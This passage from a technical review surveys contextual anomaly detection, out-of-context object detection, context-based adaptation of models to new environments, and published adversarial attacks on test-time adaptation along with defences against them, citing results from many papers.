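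Outside vision, scoring a measurement by how rare it is in its context is an established method, called conditional or contextual anomaly detection. The score is A(y | c) = −log p(y | c), which is high when y is improbable given c. Suppose a weather station reports 20°C, and its readings over the year average 11°C with a standard deviation of 7°C. The reading is only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so it looks unremarkable. But if January readings average 5°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, 20°C in January is 5 standard deviations too high, and the thermometer may be broken. In July, with an average of 19°C and the same spread as January, 20°C is normal. The same formula can score a card payment by the time of year or an engine's temperature by its load. But it needs enough data from each context. A station that opened in June has no January readings to compare against, and a detector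 trained without images of snow has a similar problem with the junction.

### Predicting an object from its surroundings

An object's context in a photograph is harder to describe than a context such as the month. In *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, Choi, Torralba and Willsky (2012) presented finding out-of-context objects as a task in its own right. They found that physical support is a useful cue. Most objects rest on something, so a car in mid-air is probably out of context.

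*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that learns such cues, called the graph contextual reasoning network (GCRN). A detector first draws boxes around the objects in a picture, and an ordinary classifier labels each object from the contents of its box alone. GCRN then predicts each label again with help from the other boxes. It uses two linked graphs, one that shares visual features between objects and one that shares their labels, positions and sizes. If an object belongs in the scene, the two predictions should agree.

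GCRN measures their disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If p(k) is the probability of class k from appearance and q(k) is its probability with context, the divergence is

D = Σₖ p(k) log [p(k) / q(k)]

Suppose the classifier gives an object in a living room a 90% chance of being an elephant and a 10% chance of being a chair, while the surroundings suggest 1% and 99%. D is then about 3.8. Now suppose the object is a person, and "person" gets 90% from appearance and 80% with context, with the rest going to "chair". D is then about 0.04. A threshold between the two values flags the elephant and accepts the person.

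GCRN trains only on ordinary photographs from MS COCO, so it needs no examples of misplaced objects. To test it, Acharya and colleagues built a set of 106,036 altered photographs called COCO-OOC. They cut objects out of some pictures and pasted them into others, putting animals, vehicles and street furniture indoors, and appliances, electronics and food outdoors. In about a third of the pictures, the object was instead two to five times its usual size.

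GCRN was also tested on OCD, a set of 11,155 computer-generated indoor scenes in which objects appear with unlikely neighbours, are the wrong size or defy gravity. The table gives its AUC for finding the misplaced object with different amounts of help.

| Information given to GCRN | COCO-OOC | OCD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes and correct labels | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| Correct boxes, predicted labels | 0.897 | 0.587 |
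| Boxes from a detector | 0.771 | Not reported |

The bottom row is closest to real use, where nobody supplies the correct boxes. The fall in AUC from 0.980 to 0.771 shows how much a context check depends on the underlying detector. In the most favourable setting, removing the graph that shares labels, positions and sizes reduced the AUC from 0.980 to 0.589, so the graph contributed most of the performance.

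GCRN scored low on OCD because it learned from photographs and then had to judge simulated rooms, where every object looks slightly different and the usual combinations of objects may differ too. It also had trouble with size on COCO-OOC, where it missed an oversized laptop and an oversized backpack. In a flat picture, an object can look large just because it is close to the camera.

### Objects without a class

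GCRN assumes that the misplaced object belongs to a known class, which rules out the mattress. The detector is trained to treat everything outside its list of classes as background, so it may not draw a box around the mattress, and a check that works on boxes would then miss it.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" class to an object detector. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, used an image generator to paint them into driving photographs, and checked the results with a second detector that can search for objects by name. They then trained an ordinary detector on the altered photographs, with every painted object labelled "unknown".

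The next table compares this detector with one trained only on the usual classes. For that second detector, any object it detected counted as a find. All three test sets consist of real photographs. Recall is the share of unknown objects found.

| Test set | Recall, usual classes only | Recall, with "unknown" class | False detections, usual classes only | False detections, with "unknown" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
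| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 85.2% | 144 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 57.3% | 6,772 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 64.6% | 3,932 | 2,565 |

The new class helped on all three sets, though in different ways. On RoadObstacle, it more than tripled recall, but about half of its detections were false. On RoadAnomaly, recall fell slightly, but false detections dropped by more than 80%. Accuracy on the usual classes fell only a little, from 42.2 to 40.6 on a 100-point scale.

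This detector learns what unfamiliar objects look like on roads, without explicitly checking whether an object suits its setting. *Zero-Shot Object-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection with Context-Aware Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the setting more directly, to identify unknown objects that a detector has found but labelled wrongly. If the detector labels a camel "horse", an image generator removes the camel and paints a horse in its place, guided by the rest of the picture. The new horse differs noticeably from the camel, more than it would from a real horse, which suggests the label is wrong. The method cannot identify an object that the detector never boxed, such as a missed mattress.

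### Separating the subject from its setting

GCRN builds its context from other labelled objects, so it can miss a clash between an object and a setting with few objects in it, such as an empty motorway. Mishra and colleagues designed CC-CLIP to compare a subject with its whole setting. It adds small trainable components to CLIP and leaves CLIP's own weights fixed.

CC-CLIP produces three descriptions of the same image, each a list of numbers: z₁ for the subject, z₂ for the setting and z₃ for the scene as a whole. During training, each must match a suitable text. The subject description of a picture of a car, for instance, must match "a photo of" a car, while the setting description must match a text about the car's surroundings. A penalty discourages the three descriptions from becoming copies of one another. CC-CLIP then combines them into a weighted sum z and compares it with two further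 texts, t₀ for the subject in a normal place and t₁ for the subject in an unusual one:

score = σ(sim(z, t₁) − sim(z, t₀))

Here sim measures similarity, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A high score means the subject and setting seem incompatible.

Unlike GCRN, CC-CLIP learns from examples of both good and bad matches. For training, Mishra and colleagues generated 23,000 pictures, called CAAD-Syn, covering 15 kinds of object and activity. People inspected every picture and removed about a fifth for faults such as wrong perspective or lighting. For testing, the researchers collected CAAD-Real, 1,026 real photographs from two free picture sites. In 479 of these photographs, the subject is in the wrong place.

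On CAAD-Real, CC-CLIP had an AUC of 0.80. The best of the other CLIP-based anomaly detectors, which mostly look for defects such as scratches, reached 0.62 after the same training, and an earlier context-reasoning network reached 0.61. CC-CLIP's AUC was 0.70 when it was trained only on normal pictures. With only one of its three descriptions, it scored between 0.59 and 0.63, which supports keeping subject and setting separate.

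An AUC of 0.80 still means CC-CLIP ranks an ordinary picture as stranger than one with a misplaced subject about one time in five. The AUC varied by category, from 0.96 for shopping carts to 0.71 for people running, the category that includes the paper's opening example of a runner on a motorway.

### Can a general vision-language model judge the scene?

A general vision-language model needs no special training set. Mishra and colleagues asked two such models to rate how normal each CAAD-Real picture was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Qwen2-VL had an AUC of 0.73, better than every specialised rival of CC-CLIP, while InternVL had 0.45. The AUCs changed to 0.70 and 0.52 when the models were asked how "typical or expected" the scene was, so the wording affects the results. Both were small versions of models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what larger or newer models can do.

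*Zero-Shot Detection of Out-of-Context Objects using Foundation Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) combines GPT-4 with a model that captions images and another that repaints parts of them. The combination was 87.3% accurate on COCO-OOC without training on that dataset. Mishra and colleagues list 84.9% for GCRN, which was designed for COCO-OOC, and 97.2% for CC-CLIP.

A general model can also miss the object it is supposed to judge. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models whether particular objects were present in photographs. They started with 50 questions whose correct answers suited the scene, then used the same pictures to ask about objects that were present but unexpected, or expected but absent. In one office picture, GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse but not a prominent train. With these harder questions, GPT-5's score on a 100-point accuracy measure fell from 100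 to about 61, and three other models' scores fell from at least 96 to about 58. GPT-5 scored 79 on a larger set of 2,000 such questions.

Fifty questions is a small test, and the unexpected objects may have been harder to see for other reasons. But ordinary detectors show a milder form of the same weakness. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how well two classes i and j go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

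NPMI(i, j) = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i, j) is the share of pictures that contain both classes. The value is 0 if the classes appear together as often as chance would predict. It rises towards 1 for pairs that regularly appear together, such as a toaster and a microwave, and is negative for pairs that appear together less often than chance, such as a toaster and a car. Across five families of modern models, recognition scores on COCO photographs were 5 to 11 percentage points lower when an object appeared with others it does not usually accompany. A context check that relies on such a model will therefore miss some misplaced objects because the model fails at the earlier step of recognising them.

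### Do results on artificial scenes carry over to real ones?

Misplaced objects are rare in photographs, so most of these studies created them artificially, and a detector may learn to recognise traces of the editing instead. COCO-OOC shows signs of this problem. As a baseline, Acharya and colleagues flagged the objects whose labels the classifier was least sure of, and got an AUC of 0.043. They explain that the classifier had been trained on all the classes, so its confidence was uninformative. But an uninformative signal should score about 0.5. This score means that the classifier was nearly always more confident about the pasted object than about the ordinary ones, perhaps because nothing stood in front of it. Flagging the most confident labels would have scored about 0.957 without using context. GCRN probably did not rely on this shortcut, since it did badly without its context graph,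 but its AUC of 0.980 is less impressive when compared with 0.957.

Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, tried to make the artificial objects blend in. An image generator replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with an object from a random class. Three large vision-language models then judged whether the new object's location and size made sense and whether it belonged with the objects around it. The models agreed on 73,929 pictures and judged the object out of place in 64,879 of them. In a sample of 1,000 of these, people agreed with the models 95.1% of the time. The resulting dataset, COinCO, has no context labels for the remaining quarter of the pictures, which include many of the borderline cases that would test a detector most.

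Yang and colleagues trained three smaller models on COinCO, one each for location, size and company, and tested them on 2,000 unaltered COCO photographs. Every object in these photographs counted as correctly placed, so any object classified as misplaced was a false positive. Training reduced the false positive rate from 52.4% to 8.6% for location and from 47.4% to 16.8% for size, but raised it from 11.0% to 13.0% for company. A system that flagged an object whenever any of the three models classified it as misplaced would flag between 17% and 38% of ordinary objects, depending on how much the models' false positives overlapped.

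Yang and colleagues take these results as proof that the models learned real principles of context rather than traces left by the image generator. The test can't quite show that, because a model that had only learned to spot badly painted objects would also accept most unaltered photographs. The training data make that explanation less likely, since their correctly placed objects were painted too. A stronger test would use real photographs of misplaced objects.

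MIT-OOC, the dataset from Choi and colleagues, has such photographs, but its test set contains only 42. CC-CLIP got 40 of them right (95.2%), and Roy and colleagues report 90.8% accuracy. The difference is about two photographs, which is too few to show which method is better.

CAAD-Real is a more useful test because it is larger and CC-CLIP was trained only on generated images. CC-CLIP's AUC of 0.80 on it shows that a fair amount of what the model learned carries over to real photographs. However, pictures on photography sites tend to be carefully composed. Someone who takes a sofa to a beach to photograph it will probably centre it in the frame, whereas a car's camera might catch a distant sofa half hidden by a barrier.

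Two other studies found that the benefit depends heavily on how closely the artificial scenes match the real ones. Ilyas and colleagues got their best results on obstacles scattered across a road ahead of the car, as in their painted scenes. They did much worse on web photographs taken from other angles, some of which showed whole flocks of sheep, whereas their training pictures never had more than three unknown objects. Gairola and colleagues trained models on pictures with deliberately unusual combinations of objects. This narrowed the performance gap between usual and unusual combinations by up to 23.0 percentage points on their generated test scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs. The generated scenes left more room for improvement because they included pairs that never occur together in COCO, but the results on them still greatly overstate the benefit on real photographs.

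### What does an alarm mean?

Even a perfect out-of-context detector would only show that an object is unusual in its setting. A real runner on the motorway is improbable, and so is the false "person" in the PercepGuard example, a car with a screen on its back. Both can get the same context score, but only the runner is a reason to brake. A road worker walking behind a barrier might trigger the same alarm and need no reaction.

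CC-CLIP can wrongly flag unusual but harmless scenes. It flagged a tent mounted on the roof of an off-road vehicle, although rooftop tents are common camping equipment. Mishra and colleagues attribute the error to gaps in the training data, and warn that ideas of what belongs where differ between cultures and regions. A detector trained mostly on scenes from one part of the world could raise more false alarms elsewhere.

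Separating these causes requires evidence other than the mismatch itself. Yang and colleagues come closest to doing this for edited images. They start with a forensic detector, which looks for traces of editing and gives each pixel a probability P of being fake. Wherever a vision-language model considers an object misplaced, they raise that probability to

P′ = min(5P, 1)

Suppose the system treats an object as fake when P, its estimated probability of being fake, is above 0.5. If a misplaced object has faint traces of editing, context raises P from 0.15 to 0.75, and the object counts as fake. If an equally misplaced object has almost no traces, context raises P only from 0.02 to 0.10, and the object counts as genuine. Context therefore strengthens an existing suspicion of tampering but can't easily create one. The adjustment improved the results of existing forensic detectors without retraining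 them.

Yang and colleagues could not use co-occurrence in this method, so they used only size and location. If a picture contains just an apple and a traffic light, their co-occurrence is suspicious, but either one could be out of place. Their test also used only pictures that contained a painted object, so it did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a genuine photograph of an odd scene. The method also would not help with stickers on a real stop sign, since the camera's image of the sign is unedited.

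Other kinds of evidence can tell other causes apart. An "unknown" class distinguishes the mattress from a familiar kind of object in the wrong place. Motion can distinguish the runner from the car with the screen, as in PercepGuard. No similar evidence identifies an input that is rare but harmless, and a system may learn to accept rooftop tents only after it has seen enough of them.

Until the cause is clear, the safest response is one that does little harm whichever explanation is true. When the car detects a person on the motorway, it could keep the label, slow down gradually and collect more evidence. Rejecting every label that doesn't fit its surroundings would protect against the attacker's screen, but the car would also ignore the runner.

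## Can a model use context to adapt to a new environment?

A car's detector trained in a warm city needs to adjust to snow, because an alarm at every snowy junction would be little use. Other images from the same drive can help, since even without labels they show how the new environment differs from the old one.

Unlabelled data can change the right answer. Suppose a model detects tumours using only the brightness of a scan. In hospital A, healthy tissue has a brightness of 40 and tumours 60. Hospital B's machine makes everything 20 units brighter, so the values there are 60 and 80. A scan with a brightness of 60 shows a tumour in A but healthy tissue in B, so no rule based on that scan alone can be right in both hospitals.

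The model can resolve this ambiguity by using other scans from the same hospital. If one scan in ten shows a tumour, the average brightness is 42 in A and 62 in B. The model can subtract the hospital's average from each scan's brightness and report a tumour if the result is above 8. A scan of 60 then gives 18 in A and −2 in B, so the model correctly reports a tumour in A and none in B. The same rule works in a new hospital whose machine adds 50 units.

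But subtracting the average fails in a cancer centre that uses the same machine as hospital A, where nine scans in ten show a tumour. The average there is 58, so a tumour gives a result of only 2, and the model reports healthy tissue. A higher average can come from a brighter machine or from more patients with tumours, and the average alone doesn't show which.

### From an average to a sequence

Blanchard and colleagues proposed learning this kind of adjustment from data in 2011. Their approach, marginal transfer learning, takes its name from the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of the inputs without their labels. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, write the general form as a prediction h(xᵢ, φᵢ), where

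φᵢ = [φ(x₁) + … + φ(xᵢ₋₁)] / (i − 1)

The function φ turns each earlier input into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists describes the environment. In the hospital example, φ(x) is just the brightness. The model trains on labelled data from several environments, so it can learn how the right label depends on the average. Blanchard and colleagues built φ from kernel functions, which measure how similar two inputs are. In adaptive risk minimization (ARM, 2021), Zhang and colleagues used a neural network for φ and trained it together with the classifier, so that the network learns which features of an environment to summarise.

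Gupta and colleagues object that an average can hide useful details of individual examples. For example, most scans in both the cancer centre and hospital B have a brightness of 60, but the rest are darker in the cancer centre and brighter in hospital B. The average brightness hides how the scans differ, although a richer choice of φ could preserve this information.

In-context risk minimization (ICRM) keeps all the earlier inputs and feeds them to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input to change its predictions without changing its weights. ICRM's examples are unlabelled, whereas those given to a language model often include answers.

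At each training step, ICRM picks one environment at random, draws t labelled examples from it and adjusts the model to reduce

Σⱼ ℓ(h(xⱼ; x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), yⱼ), for j = 1 to t

Here ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The labels serve only to score the predictions and never enter the context. The first prediction has no context and the last has t − 1 earlier inputs, so the model learns to work with different amounts of context.

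With no context, an ideal version of ICRM makes the same predictions as empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method of pooling all the training data and learning one rule. As the ideal version receives more inputs from a training environment, its predictions approach the best possible for that environment.

New environments are harder because unlabelled inputs may form two clear clusters without showing which one contains the tumours. Gupta and colleagues prove that an in-context learner can still make optimal predictions under certain assumptions, including that each label's data follow a normal distribution. The new environment must also resemble some training environment more closely than any training environment with the labels swapped. The proof shows that such a learner exists, but not that training will find it.

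### How much did the context examples help?

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image datasets. An environment is one person's handwriting in FEMNIST, one angle of rotation in Rotated MNIST, one hospital in Camelyon17 (a tumour detection task) and one type of image corruption in Tiny ImageNet-C. The table shows average accuracy in new environments with 0, 25 and 100 context examples. ERM ignores context, so it has a single value. TENT updates some of the model's weights during use.

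| Dataset | ERM | ARM | TENT | ICRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 49.5 / 83.9 / 84.6% | 78.1 / 77.9 / 83.3% | 78.7 / 87.2 / 87.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 36.5 / 94.2 / 95.5% | 94.1 / 88.0 / 94.3% | 93.6 / 96.1 / 96.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 61.2 / 59.5 / 59.7% | 67.9 / 81.8 / 89.4% | 92.0 / 90.7 / 90.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 30.8 / 31.0 / 31.0% | 31.7 / 1.6 / 2.1% | 38.3 / 39.2 / 39.2% |

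Context helped most clearly on FEMNIST. Adding 25 other characters by the same writer as context raised ICRM's average accuracy from 78.7% to 87.2%, and its accuracy for the most difficult writer from 59.8% to 69.3%. Another 75 characters added less than one percentage point to the average. ARM also benefited from context on this dataset, but it did very badly without any.

Without any context examples at test time, ICRM beat ERM by 23 points on Camelyon17, and adding examples slightly lowered its accuracy. Most of its advantage on Tiny ImageNet-C was also present without context examples. Gupta and colleagues think that training with context taught the model to extract better features from each image. The transformer alone does not explain the gain, since the same network trained without context scored 50.1% on Camelyon17, about as well as guessing.

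Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the examples had to come from the same environment. When they mixed environments in the training sequences, accuracy with 25 context examples fell from 87.2% to 81.1% on FEMNIST and from 96.1% to 92.6% on Rotated MNIST, but barely changed on the hospital and corrupted-photograph datasets. The FEMNIST and Rotated MNIST results are therefore good evidence that ICRM adapts to an environment, while the other two mainly show that it is a good way to train a classifier.

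### When can context help?

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when context can improve predictions at all. They use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), which measures how much B adds to what C already reveals about A. It is zero if B adds nothing. Let x be the input, y its label, e its environment and S a set of other inputs from that environment. Context can help only if both of these hold:

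- I(e; S | x) > 0, meaning that the other inputs add information about the environment.
- I(y; e | x) > 0, meaning that knowing the environment helps to predict the label.

These conditions are necessary but do not always suffice. They do suffice if S is large enough to identify the environment with certainty.

The first condition fails when a single input already reveals its environment. Suppose each scan has the hospital's name printed in a corner. A model can read the name and learn a separate rule for each hospital, so the other scans provide no extra information. In symbols, if e is a function of x, then p(y | x, e) = p(y | x).

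This argument applies to hospitals like those in the training data. An unfamiliar name would not indicate how bright a new hospital's scans are, so other scans from that hospital could still help. But a model that could rely on names throughout training would probably not have learned to use the other scans.

The second condition fails when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not, which is one of the kinds of shift that Groh describes. If a darker image should get the same label in every hospital, an ideal classifier can learn to label dark images correctly without information about where they came from.

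Müller and colleagues found examples of both failures in two datasets where context brought no benefit. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single picture is enough to identify its style almost perfectly. In OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, context helped identify the environment, but even a model given the correct environment label did no better than one without it.

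Müller and colleagues tested a model on artificial data from five environments. Within each environment, y rose with x, but it fell with x when all the data were pooled. An input of 2.5 could have come from any of three environments, so the model needed other inputs to identify the right one. Context improved its predictions both in familiar environments and in ones left out of the training data.

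A designer can check the second condition by training one model with environment labels and another without them. If the environment labels don't help, other inputs from the environment probably won't either. Müller and colleagues warn that this test can mislead when the models are imperfect. A weak model may fail to use helpful context, while one that is too simple for the task may benefit from context that an ideal model would not need. The latter may explain why adaptation often improves accuracy on noisy or blurred photographs, even though the noise or blur rarely changes the correct label.

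### Recognising an environment too far from training

A model that summarises its environment can also use the summary to detect whether the environment is new. Müller and colleagues measure the distance between the summary of the current inputs and the nearest summaries from training. If the distance exceeds a threshold set using data from familiar environments, the model classifies the environment as new.

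They tested this on Colored MNIST, where a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five. The labels contain deliberate errors, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The background colour predicts it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour therefore does well in training but badly in the test.

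Detecting the change requires a set of pictures rather than just one, because every combination of shape and colour occurs in all three environments. Colour and shape indicate the same label in about 70% of the pictures in one training environment and 65% in the other, but in only 30% in the test environment. Müller and colleagues used the detector to switch between an ordinary model and one that relies on shape alone.

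| Model | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on a set of pictures | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on single pictures | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching models based on a set of pictures was nearly as accurate as using the better model in each setting. But Müller and colleagues assumed that a reliable shape-only model was available, which is rarely true in real tasks.

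They also trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in spring, summer and autumn, then tested it on winter. The detector separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.58 for a detector that looked at one input at a time. But the winter predictions were poor even with context, which reduced the mean squared error only from 6.08 to 5.7, a difference within measurement uncertainty. The error in familiar seasons was about 2.1. When a model can detect an unfamiliar environment but cannot adapt to it, as happened here, an operator might prefer it to make no prediction.

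### How varied must the training be?

How well a model adapts to a new environment depends partly on the range of environments it trains on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using small transformers and artificial tasks. In each task, the label y is a weighted sum of ten input numbers, and the model must infer the weights from up to 50 labelled examples. ICRM's examples, by contrast, are unlabelled.

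The ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space. Goddard and colleagues trained each model on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, so an angle of 180 degrees would include every possible task. Models trained with angles up to about 120 degrees solved new tasks within the trained range but did much worse on tasks far outside it. Models trained with larger angles solved tasks in every direction about equally well. When the labels contained random noise, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

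The model performs well on tasks unlike any it was trained on, but the untrained region was small. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a fixed one. The threshold was much the same in three dimensions, where the share is 75%. Adding layers to the transformer did not change the threshold either.

The number of training tasks mattered as well as their range. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed even on new tasks of the same kind. However, models trained on a narrow range of tasks needed fewer examples to solve new ones within that range. For a classifier of medical scans, this suggests that training data from a hundred hospitals with the same machine may be less useful than data from ten with different machines, although hospital scans are far more complicated than the weighted sums in these experiments.

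Goddard and colleagues also point to other studies in which transformers failed to handle shifts. Some failed when the test inputs had a different distribution, and others when the relation between inputs and labels was of a new type. Goddard and colleagues suspect that more varied training could fix the first problem, and found some evidence for this.

### Adding and removing context inside a network

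A designer who already has a trained network may not want to retrain it with context. Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, change the network's internal features instead. Their method, CONTXT, first averages the features of pictures that share a setting, such as farms or beaches, to produce a context vector c for that setting. If h is the feature vector of a new picture, CONTXT replaces it with

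h′ = h + α₁(c₁ − h) + α₂(c₂ − h)

A positive weight α moves the features towards a context, and a negative one moves them away. Normally, c₁ describes the training environment and has a positive weight, while c₂ describes the new environment and has a negative one.

In one example, a standard classifier labelled a cow on a beach as a French bulldog. Adding farm context produced the correct label, "ox", but only for a narrow range of weights, and adding too much produced "barn". Also removing the beach context widened the range that worked and made the classifier more confident. Adding city context never produced the correct label.

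The formula may explain why the combination works better. With only one context, h′ = (1 − α₁)h + α₁c₁, so a weight of 1 replaces the picture's features entirely with those of an average farm. If α₁ is 0.5 and α₂ is −0.5, then h′ = h + 0.5(c₁ − c₂), so CONTXT keeps all the picture's features and adds half the average difference between a farm and a beach.

Delanois and colleagues trained one classifier on the photographs in PACS and another on pictures from a single wildlife camera, then tested them on other styles and cameras. CONTXT raised average accuracy in the new environments by 8 to 10 percentage points. The gain reached 20 points for cartoons and 25 for one camera. Adding the training context alone barely changed accuracy at low weights and reduced it at high ones, while removing the new context alone improved accuracy modestly.

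CONTXT produced gains on PACS, where Müller and colleagues found that context did not help. Their models had trained on several styles and could learn how to treat each one. The CONTXT classifier had trained only on photographs, so there was more for an adjustment to correct.

These gains may be somewhat overstated because they come from the best weights found in a search. Delanois and colleagues also assume that the operator knows which environment a picture comes from and has other pictures from it. They did not compare CONTXT with other adaptation methods on these datasets.

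CONTXT also altered the output of two Llama 3 language models that were asked to rephrase restaurant and shop reviews without changing their meaning. Adding the features of the phrase "be extremely positive" or "be extremely negative" reversed the sentiment of up to 80% of the reviews while keeping much of the original wording. Stronger settings reversed nearly all of them but made the text repetitive or incoherent.

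### Learning during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model with the unlabelled data it meets in use. Many versions start with batch normalisation, a step in which a network rescales its internal values:

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

An ordinary network uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ from its training data, while an adapting network recalculates them from the current batch, the group of inputs it is processing together. This is much like subtracting a hospital's average brightness, but the network does it to many internal values in many layers.

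TENT also updates some of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are more often correct. If the model becomes confident in its mistakes, each update reinforces them. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, TENT's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C fell from 31.7% to 1.6% without any attack.

Adaptation also creates a security problem. The prediction for one person's data depends on other people's data, so an attacker can change a patient's result without altering that patient's scan. In hospital A, the average brightness is 42 and a tumour has a brightness of 60. If an attacker supplies a fifth of the scans in the batch, each with a brightness of 100, the average rises to 53.6. The tumour is then only 6.4 above the average, and the model classifies the tissue as healthy.

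Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to demonstrate such attacks. They tested six adaptation methods by placing malicious images in batches of 200 corrupted photographs, trying to make the model give a chosen false label to another photograph that the attacker had not altered. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images, or 5% of the batch, succeeded in at least 92.8% of attempts with every method. The attack was harder on CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller images. There, malicious images succeeded in about a quarter of attempts when they made up 5% of the batch, and in at least 82.9% when they made up 20%.

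The attacker could also try to reduce accuracy overall. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on other users' photographs from 47.8% to 79.0% when the model adapted only by recalculating its batch statistics. A less noticeable attack on CIFAR-10-C changed the chosen photograph's label in more than 75% of attempts, while lowering accuracy on the others by only about 2 points. An operator who monitored average accuracy could easily miss it.

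In these experiments, Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had white-box access to the model just before it adapted and could read every other user's images in the batch. They suggest a malicious insider as one possible attacker. An ordinary customer of an online service would have neither kind of access.

### Do the attacks work under realistic limits?

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes both advantages. The attacker knows the model's original weights but not the weights after adaptation. Knowing the original weights is realistic if the service uses a public model. The attacker also can't see other users' data or submit all the malicious images before adaptation begins. The paper introduces two new attacks for these conditions and modifies several older ones to fit them, including the one by Wu and colleagues.

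The table gives error rates on other users' images for CIFAR-10-C with severe corruption. A model that did not adapt had an error rate of 43.8%. The last column uses whichever of the seven attacks did the most damage to each method.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Older attack by Wu and colleagues, adapted | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 72.4% |
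| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

The older attack was much less effective under these limits. The new attacks still made TENT and RPL much worse than a model that never adapts, but hardly affected CoTTA and ROID. An operator can therefore keep adaptation and largely avoid the damage from these attacks by choosing a method like CoTTA or ROID.

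Su and colleagues explain that TENT and RPL learn from every input, so malicious images can easily corrupt their updates. CoTTA and ROID keep a running average of the model's weights over many updates, which limits the influence of any one batch. But this did not fully protect them on every dataset. On ImageNet-C, the most damaging attacks raised CoTTA's error rate from 63.0% to 68.8% and ROID's from 53.4% to 59.9%. Both error rates were still well below the 82.1% of a model that did not adapt.

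Adaptation did not always help, even without an attacker. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT had an error rate of 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted model.

### Defences for adapting models

One defence is to limit how far a batch can move the model. Wu and colleagues mixed the batch's statistics with those from training:

μ̄ = τμₛ + (1 − τ)μₜ

Here μₛ is the mean from training and μₜ the mean from the current batch, and the standard deviation is treated similarly. A larger τ gives the attacker less influence but also reduces the benefit of adaptation. Accuracy on corrupted images held up until τ exceeded 0.6. Wu and colleagues also used only training statistics in the last few layers, where their attack had the largest effect.

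Together, these two changes lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 50% for a standard model, with almost no loss of accuracy. Starting from a model trained to resist adversarial inputs also helped, but without the two changes, an attacker who controlled 32 of the 200 images still succeeded against such a model more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues say their defences do not fully solve the problem.

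Su and colleagues recommend four practices, based on the methods that did well in their tests:

- The model ignores inputs about which it is uncertain.
- It learns from several altered versions of each input.
- It keeps a running average of its weights.
- It resets randomly chosen weights to their original values from time to time.

Filtering out uncertain inputs is a weak defence on its own, because an attacker can submit images that the model confidently misclassifies. EATA uses this kind of filter, and its error rate rose to 29.7% under an attack with confusing images and to 45.2% under one with confidently misclassified images. The running average held up better against both attacks, possibly because it does not depend on recognising malicious images.

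Monitoring the model's outputs may not be enough either. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that aims to make the model misclassify only one victim's input, without access to any other user's data. Earlier attacks of this kind affected a whole class of inputs, which could alert an operator. The new attack is designed to keep the overall pattern of predictions natural.

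The most direct protection is to stop one user's data from affecting another's results. Some methods do this by adapting to each input separately, but Wu and colleagues note that they usually perform worse than methods that use a batch. A service could also form a separate batch for each user. That would suit a hospital with thousands of scans, but a patient who uploads a single scan would give the model almost nothing to adapt to.

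Wu and colleagues expect similar risks in any method whose predictions depend on other test inputs. ICRM is one such method. Its weights stay fixed, but its predictions depend on earlier inputs, so an attacker could try to place misleading images among them. Gupta and colleagues did not test such an attack.

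## When does relying on context make a model less robust?

ICRM and similar methods use context to work out which environment their data come from. An ordinary classifier uses context more crudely. It learns from its training data that certain surroundings go with certain labels, and keeps applying those links when the setting changes. Groh gives a standard example in which most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. A model can learn to tell the animals apart by the ground, and may then label a cow on a beach as a camel. A link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a spurious correlation.

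### Why training rewards the wrong cue

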